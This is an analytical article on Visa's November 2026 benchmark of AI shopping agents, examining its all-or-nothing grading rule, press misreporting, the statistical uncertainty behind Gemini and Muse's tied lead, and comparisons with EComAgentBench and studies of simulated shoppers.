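# Why Gemini and Meta's Muse led Visa's November 2026 test of AI shopping agents

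## What the test asked the models to do

The Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark tests how well AI models shop on a person's behalf. Visa (2026) released it on 5 November with results for 22 models from 12 AI labs. Each model tried each of 15 shopping tasks three times. Two models tied for first place, each passing 82.2% of its attempts, compared with 57.2% for all 22 models together. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* in Fortune, identified the two as the "Aragon 4" version of Google's Gemini and the Wonder version of Meta's Muse. "Aragon 4" is evidently a slip for Gemini 4 Argon, the name Google uses in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026).

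"Agentic commerce" is the industry's name for buying and selling in which an AI agent does part of the shopper's work. An agent is a model (the trained AI system) plus its instructions and tools for a task, such as a search tool for a shop's catalogue. Press reports call the 22 entrants agents, while Visa mostly calls them models. Strictly speaking, the test ranks agents, because a model can only shop through the instructions and tools that Visa supplied.

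*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how ready merchants' websites are for AI shopping agents, notes that companies already sell such agents to consumers. Buying through them has developed more slowly. The paper reports that one large assistant scaled back the checkout inside its chat window in March 2026 and sent shoppers back to the merchant's own checkout. A week before the benchmark came out, Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa wanted mass adoption but that agents still made few transactions.

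### One run, from request to grade

Each of the 15 tasks is a scenario with a shopper, a set of requirements and some products to choose from. A run is one attempt by one model at one scenario. Visa gives televisions, laptops and personal care appliances as examples of the products, so the test may have included others. Roberts writes as if those three (the last being a hair appliance) were the whole list, which would mean several scenarios per product.

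Visa has described one scenario in some detail. A customer asks for help choosing a new television, mentions that a relative has recommended a brand, and adds that they hold a membership with a third-party supplier. That is all the agent gets at the start. The customer is software too: Roberts reports that another AI agent played the part, working from a list of needs, and that it volunteered some of them and kept back the rest. (How well such a simulated shopper stands in for a person is a separate problem.)

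Next, the model has to ask questions in conversation to bring out the hidden requirements, which are needs the shopper does not mention at first. Visa calls this process discovery. For the television, the hidden requirements Visa lists are a budget, "format compatibility", HDR10+ support for family videos, and gaming capabilities.

HDR, short for high dynamic range, is video with a wider span of brightness and colour than ordinary video. It comes in several formats, and a television must support a format to use the extra information in it. Some phones record in one of these formats, HDR10+, and the family videos are presumably in it. Dolby Vision is a competing format from Dolby Laboratories. Visa's American text does not name the format behind "format compatibility", but Roberts and Visa's Taiwanese announcement, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, both list Dolby Vision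 at that point. So the shopper probably needs a television that supports both formats. Many support only one, and an agent that simply followed the relative's brand tip could easily choose the wrong television.

"Gaming capabilities" is vaguer. For a television, the phrase usually covers how often the screen refreshes, how long it takes to respond to a button press, and which connections it has for a console. Roberts mentions compatibility with a child's console. He also mentions a 30-day return window, so an agent would have to check the seller's terms as well as the television's specifications. Visa does not explain whether the membership affects the right answer or is a distraction.

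The agent uses what it has found out to compare the products on offer, then either buys one or declines to buy anything. Under Visa's instructions, the agent should not buy if no product fits the requirements.

Then comes the grade. Visa puts the rule in a footnote to its announcement. To pass, a run needs "discovery of every task-defined customer requirement" and also "a correct purchase or no-purchase decision". Both halves have to hold:

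| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Every requirement discovered** | Pass: the agent bought a suitable product, or declined because none was suitable | Fail: the agent bought an unsuitable product, or declined although a suitable one was there |
| **At least one requirement missed** | Fail: the decision was right, but by luck | Fail on both counts |

The bottom-left cell is the unusual one, because the agent buys a suitable television and still fails. This would happen if the agent found out the budget and both video formats but never asked about games, and the television happened to suit the console anyway. The shopper would be happy with it, but the agent would have had no grounds for thinking it was right. Visa says the rule is meant to prevent lucky guesses. Suppose a catalogue held four televisions and only one was suitable. An agent that asked nothing and picked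 at random would be right a quarter of the time, so it would score 25% on a test that looked only at the final purchase, but 0% under Visa's rule.

The discovery requirement also prevents an agent from passing just by declining to buy. An agent that never bought anything would make the correct decision in every scenario where no product fits, but to pass, it must find out enough to know that nothing fits. If it does so and buys nothing, it passes, and the run counts as much as a successful purchase.

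The rule is also all-or-nothing, which makes it harsher than it may look. Visa and Roberts mention five television needs between them. If an agent had a 90% chance of discovering each one, independently of the others, it would discover all five in only about 59% of runs (0.9⁵). With a 97% chance for each, it would do so in about 86%. Real requirements are unlikely to be independent in this way, but the arithmetic suggests that fairly small differences in questioning could produce large differences in pass rate, the share of runs that passed.

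The pass rate understates how often shoppers would have got a suitable outcome by the number of runs in the bottom-left cell, which Visa's announcement does not give. "Task-defined" also means that the list of needs was fixed in advance, so an agent gets no credit for a sensible question about, say, the size of the living room if room size is not on the list.

Visa calls the benchmark the first of its kind, but the footnote limits that claim to the two-part rule. The limit is necessary because earlier tests of shopping agents also included hidden requirements. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), which appeared in June, tested seven models on 662 tasks based on real Amazon products and reviews. The researchers, who work at the online marketplace Shopee, split each shopper's needs among the opening request, a profile that the agent had to look up, and scripted answers to questions. Their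 agents had to choose a single product, though, so the tasks had no equivalent of Visa's correct refusal, and Visa's narrower claim holds up against this benchmark.

### 990 runs, and two mistakes in the press

Each of the 22 models attempted each of the 15 scenarios three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in total.

Visa says it gave every model three attempts at each of the 15 scenarios, or 45 attempts in total, but some press accounts get this wrong. EconoTimes' *Visa Finds Shopping Agents Complete Purchases in About 57% of Trials* (2026) reported that Visa tested the agents "15 times each". The mistake may come from Fortune, where Roberts wrote of 15 separate shopping expeditions by each agent, which correctly describes the scenarios but leaves out the repeats. The scores are consistent with 45 attempts but not with 15. A score of 82.2% is 37 passes out of 45, whereas 12 passes out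 of 15 would be 80% and 13 would be 86.7%. The lowest score, 28.9%, is 13 out of 45 and is also impossible with 15 attempts.

The other mistake is the EconoTimes headline's claim that agents completed purchases in about 57% of trials. Roberts makes a similar mistake in writing that the top two made a successful purchase 82% of the time. Both figures are pass rates, which include correct refusals to buy and exclude purchases made in failed runs. The overall rate of 57.2% works out to 566 passes and 424 failures, and Visa reports that the AI still bought something in 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 229. Visa's announcement does not give the number of passes that were purchases. If all 566 were, agents bought something in about 80% of runs. The purchase rate would be 57% only if there were also about 229 correct refusals.

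A week after the American release, Visa's Taiwanese announcement gave the overall pass rate as 56.6%, which is 560 of 990 runs, six fewer than in the American release. Both 蘇 and 三立新聞網's *Visa首創業界 「AI智慧購物評測」* (2026) carried that number, so it is not one outlet's typing error. The difference is too small to matter, but somebody seems to have recounted or regraded the runs. Neither report gives a reason.

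### Missing details and untested steps

Four parts of the design are absent from Visa's announcement and from the press coverage:

- the product catalogue, including how many scenarios had no suitable product
- the instructions and tools that the models received
- any limit on the number of turns in a conversation
- the method of grading.

Visa refers readers to a whitepaper, which 蘇 credits to Visa Research, and to a website called Visa Payments Frontier, where people can try the test themselves and watch replays of the AI attempts. Searches turned up neither the whitepaper nor any of the four details, though some of those details may well be in the whitepaper or on the site.

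These omissions matter because they leave unclear what the test measured. If the agent's instructions told it to find every requirement before deciding, the test measured how thoroughly models follow an order. If the instructions just told it to help the customer, the test measured whether models ask questions without being told to. A tight limit on turns would favor models that put several questions in one message, while a loose one would favor models that keep asking over many messages. Roberts writes that the agent had to get the missing information "in a reasonable time", which suggests a limit but gives no number.

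Grading is also difficult because a person or program had to decide whether an agent had discovered a requirement. That is easy when the agent asks about the budget and the shopper names a sum, but harder when the agent proposes a television with HDR10+ and the shopper just agrees that it sounds good. A fixed checklist and an AI judge could easily disagree about a case like that, and under an all-or-nothing rule, one disagreement changes the result of the whole run.

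For comparison, Du and colleagues state in their abstract that an agent has 100 tool calls to finish a task (a tool call is one use of a search or another function), that the answers to its questions are scripted, and that the grading traces each failure to a particular requirement and where that requirement was hidden. An outsider can use this information to begin to work out why one model beat another. Visa's announcement gives too little detail to do the same, which weakens every explanation of the Gemini and Muse lead.

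Visa plans to extend the test to checkout, payment and placing an order, so the first round covered none of these. A "purchase" in the results is a decision to buy, and the models didn't complete any orders. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Roberts that the test focused on product discovery, which he called just one element of this kind of commerce.

The remaining elements are hard in different ways. An agent on the open web may not reach the product page. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, wrote in September that merchants' older security systems often flag a legitimate agent as a threat (Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch*). For this reason, *Get In, Decide, Prove* reverses Visa's design by keeping the agent's task fixed and varying the merchant. One of its questions is whether an agent can reach an offer and its terms by a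 route the merchant permits. Roberts describes the law as unsettled on who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. A high score in Visa's test is evidence about the conversation and the choice, but provides little evidence about these other elements.

### Visa's stake in the subject

Visa has a commercial interest in AI shopping agents because it sells services that let them pay, under the name Visa Intelligent Commerce. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a partnership to build its payments into the products of OpenAI, whose models were among those tested. Visa's role includes authorising payments, identifying agents, monitoring for fraud, and replacing card details with codes that work only for a particular agent and use. Among the measures Visa listed alongside the partnership was Agent Score, which lets merchants check whether AI agents can navigate a website. The Payments Frontier site,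 which now hosts the benchmark, was already taking enquiries about Agent Score in August, according to the listing in Ora's *visapaymentsfrontier.io* (2026).

Meta, one of the joint winners, also has ties to Visa. Forestell put the number of partner companies at more than 100 in September and named a Meta autofill feature among the services already running on Visa's system.

Visa says the benchmark is not directly part of Visa Intelligent Commerce and is "complementary research designed to benefit the wider industry". The research may be useful to everyone, but the result also suits a company that sells itself on trust. Forestell's article cites a survey in which 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, rising to 61% if Visa secured the transaction. A test in which AI shoppers fail 43% of the time makes Visa's pitch easier, unless it puts people off using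 agents at all. The result is somewhat at odds with Forestell's statement, eight weeks earlier, that wider adoption is "not a question of AI model capabilities" because AI already finds products quite well.

None of this is evidence that Visa tilted the ranking. An OpenAI model placed sixth, which would be unlikely if Visa had wanted to favor its partners. A more practical worry is that Visa shared the benchmark with leading model providers for feedback, as it mentions near the end of the announcement. It does not name the providers or say whether they saw the scenarios before or after the runs that produced the scores.

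## The scores, model by model

Visa's announcement gives the highest and lowest scores and the overall average, but no model names. The names come from Roberts's Fortune article, which places four of the 22 models. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Place | Model | Pass rate | Runs passed, of 45 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 82.2% | 37 | 69–91% |
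| 1 (tied) | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 82.2% | 37 | 69–91% |
| 3 | A Claude model (Anthropic), version unknown | 76% | 34 | 61–86% |
| 4–5 | | | | |
| 6 | An OpenAI model, version unknown | 64% | 29 | 50–77% |
| 7–21 | | | | |
| 22 | Unknown | 28.9% | 13 | 18–43% |

The rounded scores for third and sixth place also each match only one number of passes. For example, 76% must be 34 passes, because 33 would round to 73% and 35 to 78%.

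### Which models these are

Roberts also gets the other leader's name wrong. In the same sentence as "Aragon 4", he writes "Meta's Making", but he must mean Meta's Muse, which he names correctly in his opening paragraph.

The exact versions are a little less certain. Google has more than one Gemini 4, so "Argon" is needed to identify the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) mentions another, Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta's October announcement introduced both Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Roberts's "Wonder version" most naturally means Muse Wonder, but he may not have known that there were two.

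He identifies the third-place agent only as "a Claude agent", Claude being Anthropic's family of models. Visa may well have tested a Claude older than Fable 5.2, because Fable 5.2 took the top spot on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of AI models reported by PYMNTS, in the week after Visa published its results. The version of the OpenAI model in sixth place is just as unclear.

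These places rank individual models, not companies. Twelve labs supplied the 22 models, so at least one lab had more than one in the test. The models in fourth and fifth place could come from labs already in the table or from others.

### What the blank rows must add up to

Visa has published all 22 scores in a chart of pass rate against cost per shopping inquiry, which Roberts reproduces. Searches turned up no text list of the scores, so the table leaves those places blank.

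The ranking and the published total limit what the other 17 models could have scored. The fourth and fifth models scored no more than the third and no less than the sixth, so each passed between 29 and 34 runs. All 22 models together passed 566 runs, and the five with known scores account for 150, which leaves 416 for the other 17. Subtracting 58 to 68 for fourth and fifth place leaves about 350 for the 15 models from seventh to 21st, an average pass rate of about 52%.

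The models in the middle of the ranking passed only about half their runs. The OpenAI model in sixth place scored 12 points above that group's average and 18 points below the leaders.

### How far the order can be trusted

A model that passed 37 of 45 runs would probably not pass exactly 37 if Visa ran the test again, because the simulated shopper might word an answer differently or the model might open with a different question. A buyer would want to know the model's true pass rate, the share it would pass over a very large number of runs, and 45 runs give only a rough estimate of it.

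The last column of the table shows how rough. It gives 95% Wilson intervals, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. Such an interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed score. If someone repeated the whole test many times and worked out a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed pass rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the formula is:

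- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the leaders, p is 37/45 and n is 45, which gives a centre of 79.7% and a half-width of 11.0 points, so the interval runs from 69% to 91%. The centre is a little below the score because the formula pulls extreme results towards 50%, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples than the simpler textbook one.

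The intervals for first, third and sixth place all overlap, but overlap alone does not settle whether two models differ. It is better to calculate a range for the gap itself. These ranges combine the two Wilson intervals (a method due to the statistician Robert Newcombe):

| Comparison | Gap in runs | Gap in points | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Muse | 0 | 0 | −16 to +16 |
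| Either leader and third place | 3 | 6.7 | −10 to +23 |
| Either leader and sixth place | 8 | 17.8 | −1 to +35 |
| Sixth place and the lowest score | 16 | 35.6 | +15 to +52 |
| Either leader and the lowest score | 24 | 53.3 | +34 to +67 |

A negative number means that the lower-placed model could be the better one. Only three runs separate the leaders from the Claude model, and the range for that gap runs from Claude being 10 points better to 23 points worse. Even if the published scores equaled the true rates, the Claude model would beat a given leader in about 18% of repeat tests and tie with it in another 8%.

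The tie at the top isn't evidence that Gemini and Muse are equally good, and one could be much better than the other. Two models with the same true rate of 82% would tie only about one time in nine, and two with somewhat different rates would tie nearly as often.

The leaders are probably better than the OpenAI model in sixth place, but how much better is very unclear. The range for the gap barely includes zero, and the chance of a gap this large between two equally good models is 6% to 10%, depending on which of the usual tests is used.

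#### The same 15 scenarios, three times each

All of these ranges treat the 45 runs as independent, but they were not, because each model attempted the same 15 scenarios three times. A model that tends to misread one product's specifications may well fail that scenario all three times, and the second and third failures add little new information.

This matters a lot for the gap between first and third place, which was three runs, because each scenario was attempted three times. The Claude model could have matched the leaders on 14 scenarios and fallen to third because of one, such as shopping for a television or a hair dryer.

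The correlation ρ measures this dependence, from 0 (the three attempts are unrelated) to 1 (they always have the same result). Forty-five runs in groups of three give as much information as 45 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent runs, which is between 15 and 45. The published rate at which all three attempts passed suggests a ρ of around 0.35, equivalent to about 26 independent runs, but this estimate is rough because it depends on an assumption about how widely the 22 models' true rates vary. With 26 independent runs, the leaders' interval widens from 69–91% to about 64–92%. With 15, it would be 57–94%.

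The wider intervals are the right ones for judging how well a model shops in general, because a different set of 15 scenarios might have suited a different model. The plain intervals are enough for predicting a second round on the *same* scenarios, and if anything are slightly too wide for that.

Every model faced the same scenarios, so an analyst could get more out of the existing data by comparing two models scenario by scenario. A task that was hard for both would then no longer obscure the difference between them. This requires the results for each scenario, which neither Visa's announcement nor Fortune gives. Roberts says Visa's website shows the outcome of each agent's shopping trips, so someone could probably make the comparison from the site.

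#### How large a test would settle it

Researchers planning a comparison usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real gap of a given size four times out of five. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs that each model needs is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 combines the 80% power with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Comparing 82% with 76% requires about 720 runs per model, or about 580 using the unrounded scores, which are slightly further apart. A rough figure of 700 is some 15 times as many as Visa ran. With 45 independent runs, the power is about 12%, so the test would miss a real gap of this size nearly nine times out of ten.

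The extra runs would need to be mostly new scenarios, because running the same 15 scenarios 47 times each would not be enough, for the reason above. That is a reasonable requirement, since EComAgentBench, the Shopee researchers' test, has 662 tasks. Telling first place from sixth, where the gap is much larger, would take about 93 independent runs per model, roughly twice what Visa had.

#### Luck at the top of the list

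Gemini and Muse probably have true pass rates somewhat below the measured 82.2%. They made headlines because they scored highest out of 22 models, and a model is more likely to come first in a round where luck helped it.

With 22 models, chance alone can produce a wide spread of scores. If every model had the same true rate of 57.2%, over 45 independent runs each, the best score would average about 71% and the worst about 43%. That gap would not reflect any difference in shopping ability.

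But the actual scores ranged much more widely than that, from 28.9% to 82.2%. A model with a true pass rate of 57.2% would pass 37 or more of its 45 runs less than once in a thousand times, yet two of the 22 models, Gemini and Muse, did. So the models do differ, and these two are well above average. The other 20 together passed 54.7% of their runs. Gemini and Muse's lead over the lowest-scoring model is beyond reasonable doubt, and would be even if the 45 runs held only as much information as 15 independent ones. The sixth-placed model is also ahead of the lowest one.

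45 runs are too few to show that Gemini and Muse are better than the Claude model in third place, or that either is better than the other. The result supports placing them in the leading group, but not calling them the best AI shoppers.

### Visa's two sets of figures

The full set of results that Visa released in Taiwan on 12 November, as reported by 蘇, has a lower overall pass rate than the American set, and several of its group averages are lower too. The last column here is again calculated, and it gives a range where the Taiwanese figure is a rounded percentage.

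| Figure | US, 5 November | Taiwan, 12 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs passed | 57.2% | 56.6% | 6 fewer of 990 |
| Highest score | 82.2% | 82.2% | none |
| Lowest score | 28.9% | 28.9% | none |
| Five models that discovered the most | 70.2% | 68% | 4 to 6 fewer of 225 |
| Five models that discovered the least | 44.4% | 44.4% | none |
| Five costliest models | 67.1% | 65% | 4 or 5 fewer of 225 |
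| Five cheapest models | 50.2% | 50% | none, or 1 fewer |
| Scenarios passed on all three attempts | 34.2% | 33% | 3 to 5 fewer of 330 |
| Failed runs that ended in a purchase | 54% | 53% | between 5 fewer and 3 more |

Rounding cannot account for this. It could turn 50.2% into 50%, but not 70.2% into 68% or 67.1% into 65%.

The Taiwanese total is missing six passes. If each group contained the same five models both times, models that were good at discovery lost most of those passes, and so did expensive models. The five most expensive models lost four or five of the six, and models outside that group lost the rest, so at least two models must have lost passes.

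The last row suggests that at least half of the difference in failures comes from runs in which the agent bought nothing. The Taiwanese set has six more failures, but at most three more failures with a purchase, and possibly none. That would fit a change in how Visa graded some refusals to buy, but also other changes, such as replacing a few faulty runs with new ones.

Visa's American release carries no correction, and searches found no explanation from the company for the second set of figures. The Taiwanese figures came out later, but the Taiwanese office could have worked from an older draft, so the dates do not show which set is right. In Brazil, *Agentes de IA naufragam em teste de compras autônomas promovido pela Visa* (Leme, 2026) still gave the American failure rate of 42.8% on 19 November, but this shows only that the figure was still in circulation a week later.

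Six runs hardly affect the overall average, but they could matter for the ranking, because only three runs separate first from third. The named scores for third and sixth place come from Roberts's article of 5 November, the day of the American release. 蘇 gives only the highest and lowest individual scores. The Claude model, the OpenAI model or both may have slightly different scores in the second set.

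Even the tie is uncertain in 蘇's report. Visa's English text refers to "the highest-scoring models", in the plural, each with 82.2%, but the Chinese sentence in the report can mean one model or several. The Taiwanese figures show that at least one model had 37 passes, but not whether both Gemini and Muse did.

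## Learning what the shopper needs

The agent first has to discover every requirement on the shopper's list, so a run can fail before the agent has looked at a single product. Visa's main finding about what separates the models is that the five that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs (158 of 225), while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4% (100 of 225).

The 12 models in between must account for the other 308 passes in 540 runs, or 57.0%. The pass rate therefore rises by about 13 points from the models worst at discovery to the middle group, and by about 13 more from the middle group to the best. The 26-point gap between the two ends is too large to be a fluke. Even if each model's 45 runs are only as informative as 26 independent ones, the 95% range for the gap is roughly 14 to 37 points for these ten models. The gap is about two points smaller on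 the later Taiwanese figures in 蘇's report.

### Were Gemini and Muse among the best discoverers?

Gemini and Muse were probably better at learning what the shopper needed, but nobody has confirmed it. Neither Visa's announcement nor Roberts's article gives a discovery rate for any single model, and searches found none elsewhere.

A run passes only if the agent discovers every requirement, so given their scores, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder must each have done this in at least 37 of their 45 runs. If each run had five independent requirements, as in the earlier arithmetic, an agent would have to discover each requirement about 96% of the time to do that.

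The group total is also evidence that at least one of the two leaders was among the five best discoverers, which together passed 158 runs. Without the leaders, the five highest scorers could have passed at most 160: 34 each for third, fourth and fifth place, and 29 each for sixth and seventh. A top discovery group with neither leader would therefore have to be more or less exactly the next five models in the ranking, all with nearly their highest possible scores. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence. The evidence for either leader individually is weaker, because a group with only one of them could reach 158 much more easily.

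The same sums show that at least one of the five best shoppers was not among the five best discoverers. The top five models by pass rate passed between 166 and 176 runs, at least eight more than the top five discoverers. The model outside the top discovery group is most likely the fourth or fifth by pass rate, because a lower pass rate sets a lower minimum for discovery, but the published numbers don't rule out Gemini or Muse.

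Visa also doesn't explain how it measured discovery. It could have counted the requirements each agent found or the runs in which the agent found all of them, and the two counts could put different models in the top five. A model that nearly always misses just one requirement would score well on the first count and poorly on the second.

### How much of the link is built into the score

Discovery and passing go together partly by definition. A run with a missed requirement always fails, so a model's pass rate is the product of two other rates:

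pass rate = (share of runs with full discovery) × (share of those runs with a correct decision)

A model that discovers more about what the shopper needs will tend to score higher even if the extra knowledge doesn't improve its choices. Similarly, if a maths exam gives no marks for an answer without working, students who write out more of their working will get higher marks, but this doesn't show that writing it out led them to better answers.

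Here are two invented sets of results, both of which fit Visa's published figures:

| | Runs with full discovery, of 225 | Correct decisions among those runs | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only discovery differs** | | | |
| Five best discoverers | 186 | 85% | 158 |
| Five worst discoverers | 118 | 85% | 100 |
| **Mostly decisions differ** | | | |
| Five best discoverers | 203 | 78% | 158 |
| Five worst discoverers | 180 | 56% | 100 |

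In the upper half of the table, all ten models choose equally well once they know everything the shopper needs, so discovery explains the whole gap of 58 passes. In the lower half, the models that are worst at discovery still find everything 80% of the time, and their main problem is picking a product. Raising their decision rate to that of the models best at discovery would close 40 passes of the 58-pass gap. Visa's finding is consistent with both situations.

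Under this formula, a pass rate of 82.2% requires both rates to be at least 82.2%, because neither can exceed 100%. Gemini and Muse were therefore good at both discovery and deciding, whereas a model with the average score of 57.2% could be excellent at one step and poor at the other.

To find out at which step the leaders pulled ahead, an analyst would need three counts for each model: the runs with full discovery, the correct decisions among those runs, and the correct decisions among the remaining runs. The first two would show how much of the leaders' advantage came from each step. The third would test whether agents choose better when they know more, which is the common-sense idea behind Visa's finding. If agents chose correctly nearly as often when they had missed a requirement, then the missing knowledge lowered their pass rates without hurting the shopper much.

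The comparison would have to be within each scenario, because a simple scenario could make both steps easy and produce a correlation unrelated to the models. Visa must have these counts, since it had to check both conditions to grade the runs.

Visa could test this more cleanly by running the 15 scenarios again and giving each agent the full list of requirements at the start. If the 22 scores were then close together, the original gap would have come from how well the models found out what the shopper needed. If Gemini and Muse kept most of their lead, it would have come from how they read specifications and weighed products.

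### How discovery goes wrong

The following conversation is constructed for illustration and does not come from Visa's test. A man wants a laptop for his daughter, who is about to start university, and mentions that her cousin is very happy with his. His full list has five more items:

- a price of no more than $1,200
- Windows, because her course uses a drawing program that runs on nothing else
- a weight under 1.5 kg
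- an HDMI port for the projectors in the studio
- a warranty with repairs on campus.

The agent begins by asking whether he has any preferences. He says not really, just something good. The question is too vague because it leaves the shopper to guess which facts matter, and the agent doesn't learn about the weight limit. Asking how she will get to her classes would probably have brought it up.

Next, the agent asks what she will be studying, which is a much better question. He says architecture. The agent replies that this sounds exciting and moves on to the budget. It doesn't use the clue to ask which software the course requires, so it never learns about Windows.

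The shopper says his budget is $1,200 at most. The agent searches the catalogue and reads ten product pages, but by the end it is comparing two laptops priced at $1,349 and $1,399 and is no longer using the limit he gave.

The agent never asks what she will plug the laptop into, so the HDMI port does not come up. Finally, the man mentions that the university sent a letter about repairs, which he would have to find. The agent has already chosen the $1,349 laptop and buys it, though one more question would have revealed the warranty requirement.

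So the agent discovered one of the five requirements, the budget, and then ignored it. Most graders would call this a decision error, because the shopper stated the limit and the agent acknowledged it. A stricter grader might count the budget as discovered only if it appeared in the agent's final reasoning. Any split of Visa's failures into discovery errors and decision errors would therefore depend on which standard the graders used.

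These mistakes also need different remedies. An agent that never asks questions can follow a checklist, but a checklist helps little with following up an answer, because the right second question depends on knowing, for example, that architecture students use specialised software. An agent that forgets needs to keep better track of information over a long task. An agent that stops asking too early needs better judgement about when it has learned enough, since real shoppers get fed up with endless questions.

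### Evidence from EComAgentBench

Visa's announcement does not break down the agents' failures by type. EComAgentBench, the Shopee researchers' test from June, does, but its seven models are older and include neither Gemini nor Muse.

Each of its 662 tasks has about ten requirements. On average, six are in the opening request, two in the shopper's profile and two in the scripted answers. Every scripted answer has seven to ten trigger words, and the agent receives the answer if its question contains one of them. Otherwise, it receives a reply that expresses uncertainty and invites a more specific question. The agent can ask up to ten times. It succeeds if it recommends the product the researchers had in mind or another that meets every requirement.

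Du and colleagues counted 12,467 failed requirements across the seven models, about 27% of the total. By type, 81.5% of them were plain product attributes such as colour or connector. That is mostly because attributes are the commonest type. The models had the lowest success rate on requirements about what reviewers say, meeting between 34% and 67% of them. The researchers' success rates also make it possible to work out roughly where the failed requirements came from:

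| Where the agent could find the requirement | Requirements, all seven models | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27,951 | about 5,240 | 19% |
| Shopper's profile | 9,282 | about 3,690 | 40% |
| Answers to questions | 9,282 | about 3,530 | 38% |

Agents failed to meet requirements missing from the shopper's opening request about twice as often as those stated in it. This is consistent with the premise of Visa's test, that agents struggle with hidden requirements.

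But in the middle row, nearly every model opened the profile, which takes no skill in conversation, yet the models failed its requirements slightly more often than the ones they had to ask about. Du and colleagues conclude that the models have more trouble using hidden information than retrieving it. The forgotten budget in the laptop example is a failure of this kind. If the same is true of Visa's 22 models, a good part of the difference between them may come from how they use what they learn when they choose a product.

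#### Hints are not the same as secrets

Average accuracy in the study fell from 51.8% on tasks with no more than one implicit requirement to 36.1% with two and 27.2% with three or more. An implicit requirement is included in the opening request but described indirectly. For example, a shopper wants a charger with the "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", and the agent has to work out that this means micro-USB.

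The drop from 51.8% to 27.2% is therefore about understanding what the shopper has already said, which asking more questions would not necessarily fix. The closest parallel in the laptop example is the architecture clue. Visa's television shopper, by contrast, reveals very little at first, so the drop should not count as a replication of Visa's discovery result. Extra requirements did not in themselves lower scores. The models scored 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and about 43% on tasks with more.

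#### Asking more did not help

If discovery through conversation drives success, the models that ask more questions should do better on the requirements that only come out by asking. In EComAgentBench, they hardly did:

| Model | Questions per task | Point in the run of the first question | Ask-only requirements met | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 68.6% | 57.1% |
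| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 6% | 70.9% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 64.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 18% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.4 | 50% | 59.9% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 27% | 60.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 42% | 45.4% | 19.5% |

OpenAI's three GPT models asked the shopper questions early and often. Claude Opus, Kimi and MiniMax searched the catalogue at length first and asked questions in only 10–20% of tasks, even though their instructions told them to ask. On average, the GPT models met 65% of the requirements that could be learned only by asking, and the other three met 64%.

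Claude Opus is the oddest case. It asked 0.3 questions for every two ask-only requirements, so it can have uncovered at most about 15% of them, assuming that each question revealed no more than one. Yet its recommendations met 68.6%. It also failed to finish 15% of its tasks. If those runs met none of the requirements, its finished runs met about 81%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, which asked the most questions.

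It managed this because the opening requests give six unusually specific requirements. A patient search of the catalogue's 3.7 million products often leads to the one product the researchers had in mind, which necessarily meets the hidden requirements too. More than 95% of all correct answers were that exact product.

The researchers' worked example shows the difference from Visa's rule. GPT-5.4 is looking for a wireless charger, and the script withholds two requirements, an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection. The model asks five questions. Four reveal neither requirement, including two about the type of USB connector, which apparently did not contain the right word. The fifth reveals the rating requirement. The model never uncovers the USB requirement but recommends a charger that happens to have USB. It gets full credit, whereas Visa's test would have failed the run.

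The script is partly at fault there, since a person asked about micro-USB and USB-C would surely have mentioned wanting USB. Such misses seem rare, though. When Du and colleagues checked 651 well-aimed questions, the script failed to respond properly to 24 (3.7%).

EComAgentBench partly supports Visa's findings. In both tests, hidden requirements were a serious obstacle and models differed widely. The tests differ on whether better questioning goes with better results, most likely because Visa's score rewards the questioning itself. EComAgentBench is the closest test to Visa's without that rule, and asking questions has almost no advantage there.

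Discovery probably gave agents some real benefit in Visa's test. A brand tip and a membership narrow down a choice of televisions less than six specifications narrow down a choice of chargers, so an agent that skipped the questions would have had little basis for choosing. The scoring rule probably also accounts for a large part of the 26-point gap. The published figures don't allow a more precise estimate of either effect.

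### Do simulated shoppers answer as people do?

In Visa's test, the shopper was also an AI model. Neither Visa nor Roberts names it, and Visa's announcement does not mention comparing the model's answers with those of real people. Several research groups made such comparisons in 2026, and their results are not reassuring.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study. In it, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customers. Then 31 AI models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

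The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all their details at the start, put up with the agent's mistakes and rarely got annoyed. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Stronger models were not reliably more lifelike, and a prompt that told one model to behave more like the human participants made it less realistic overall.

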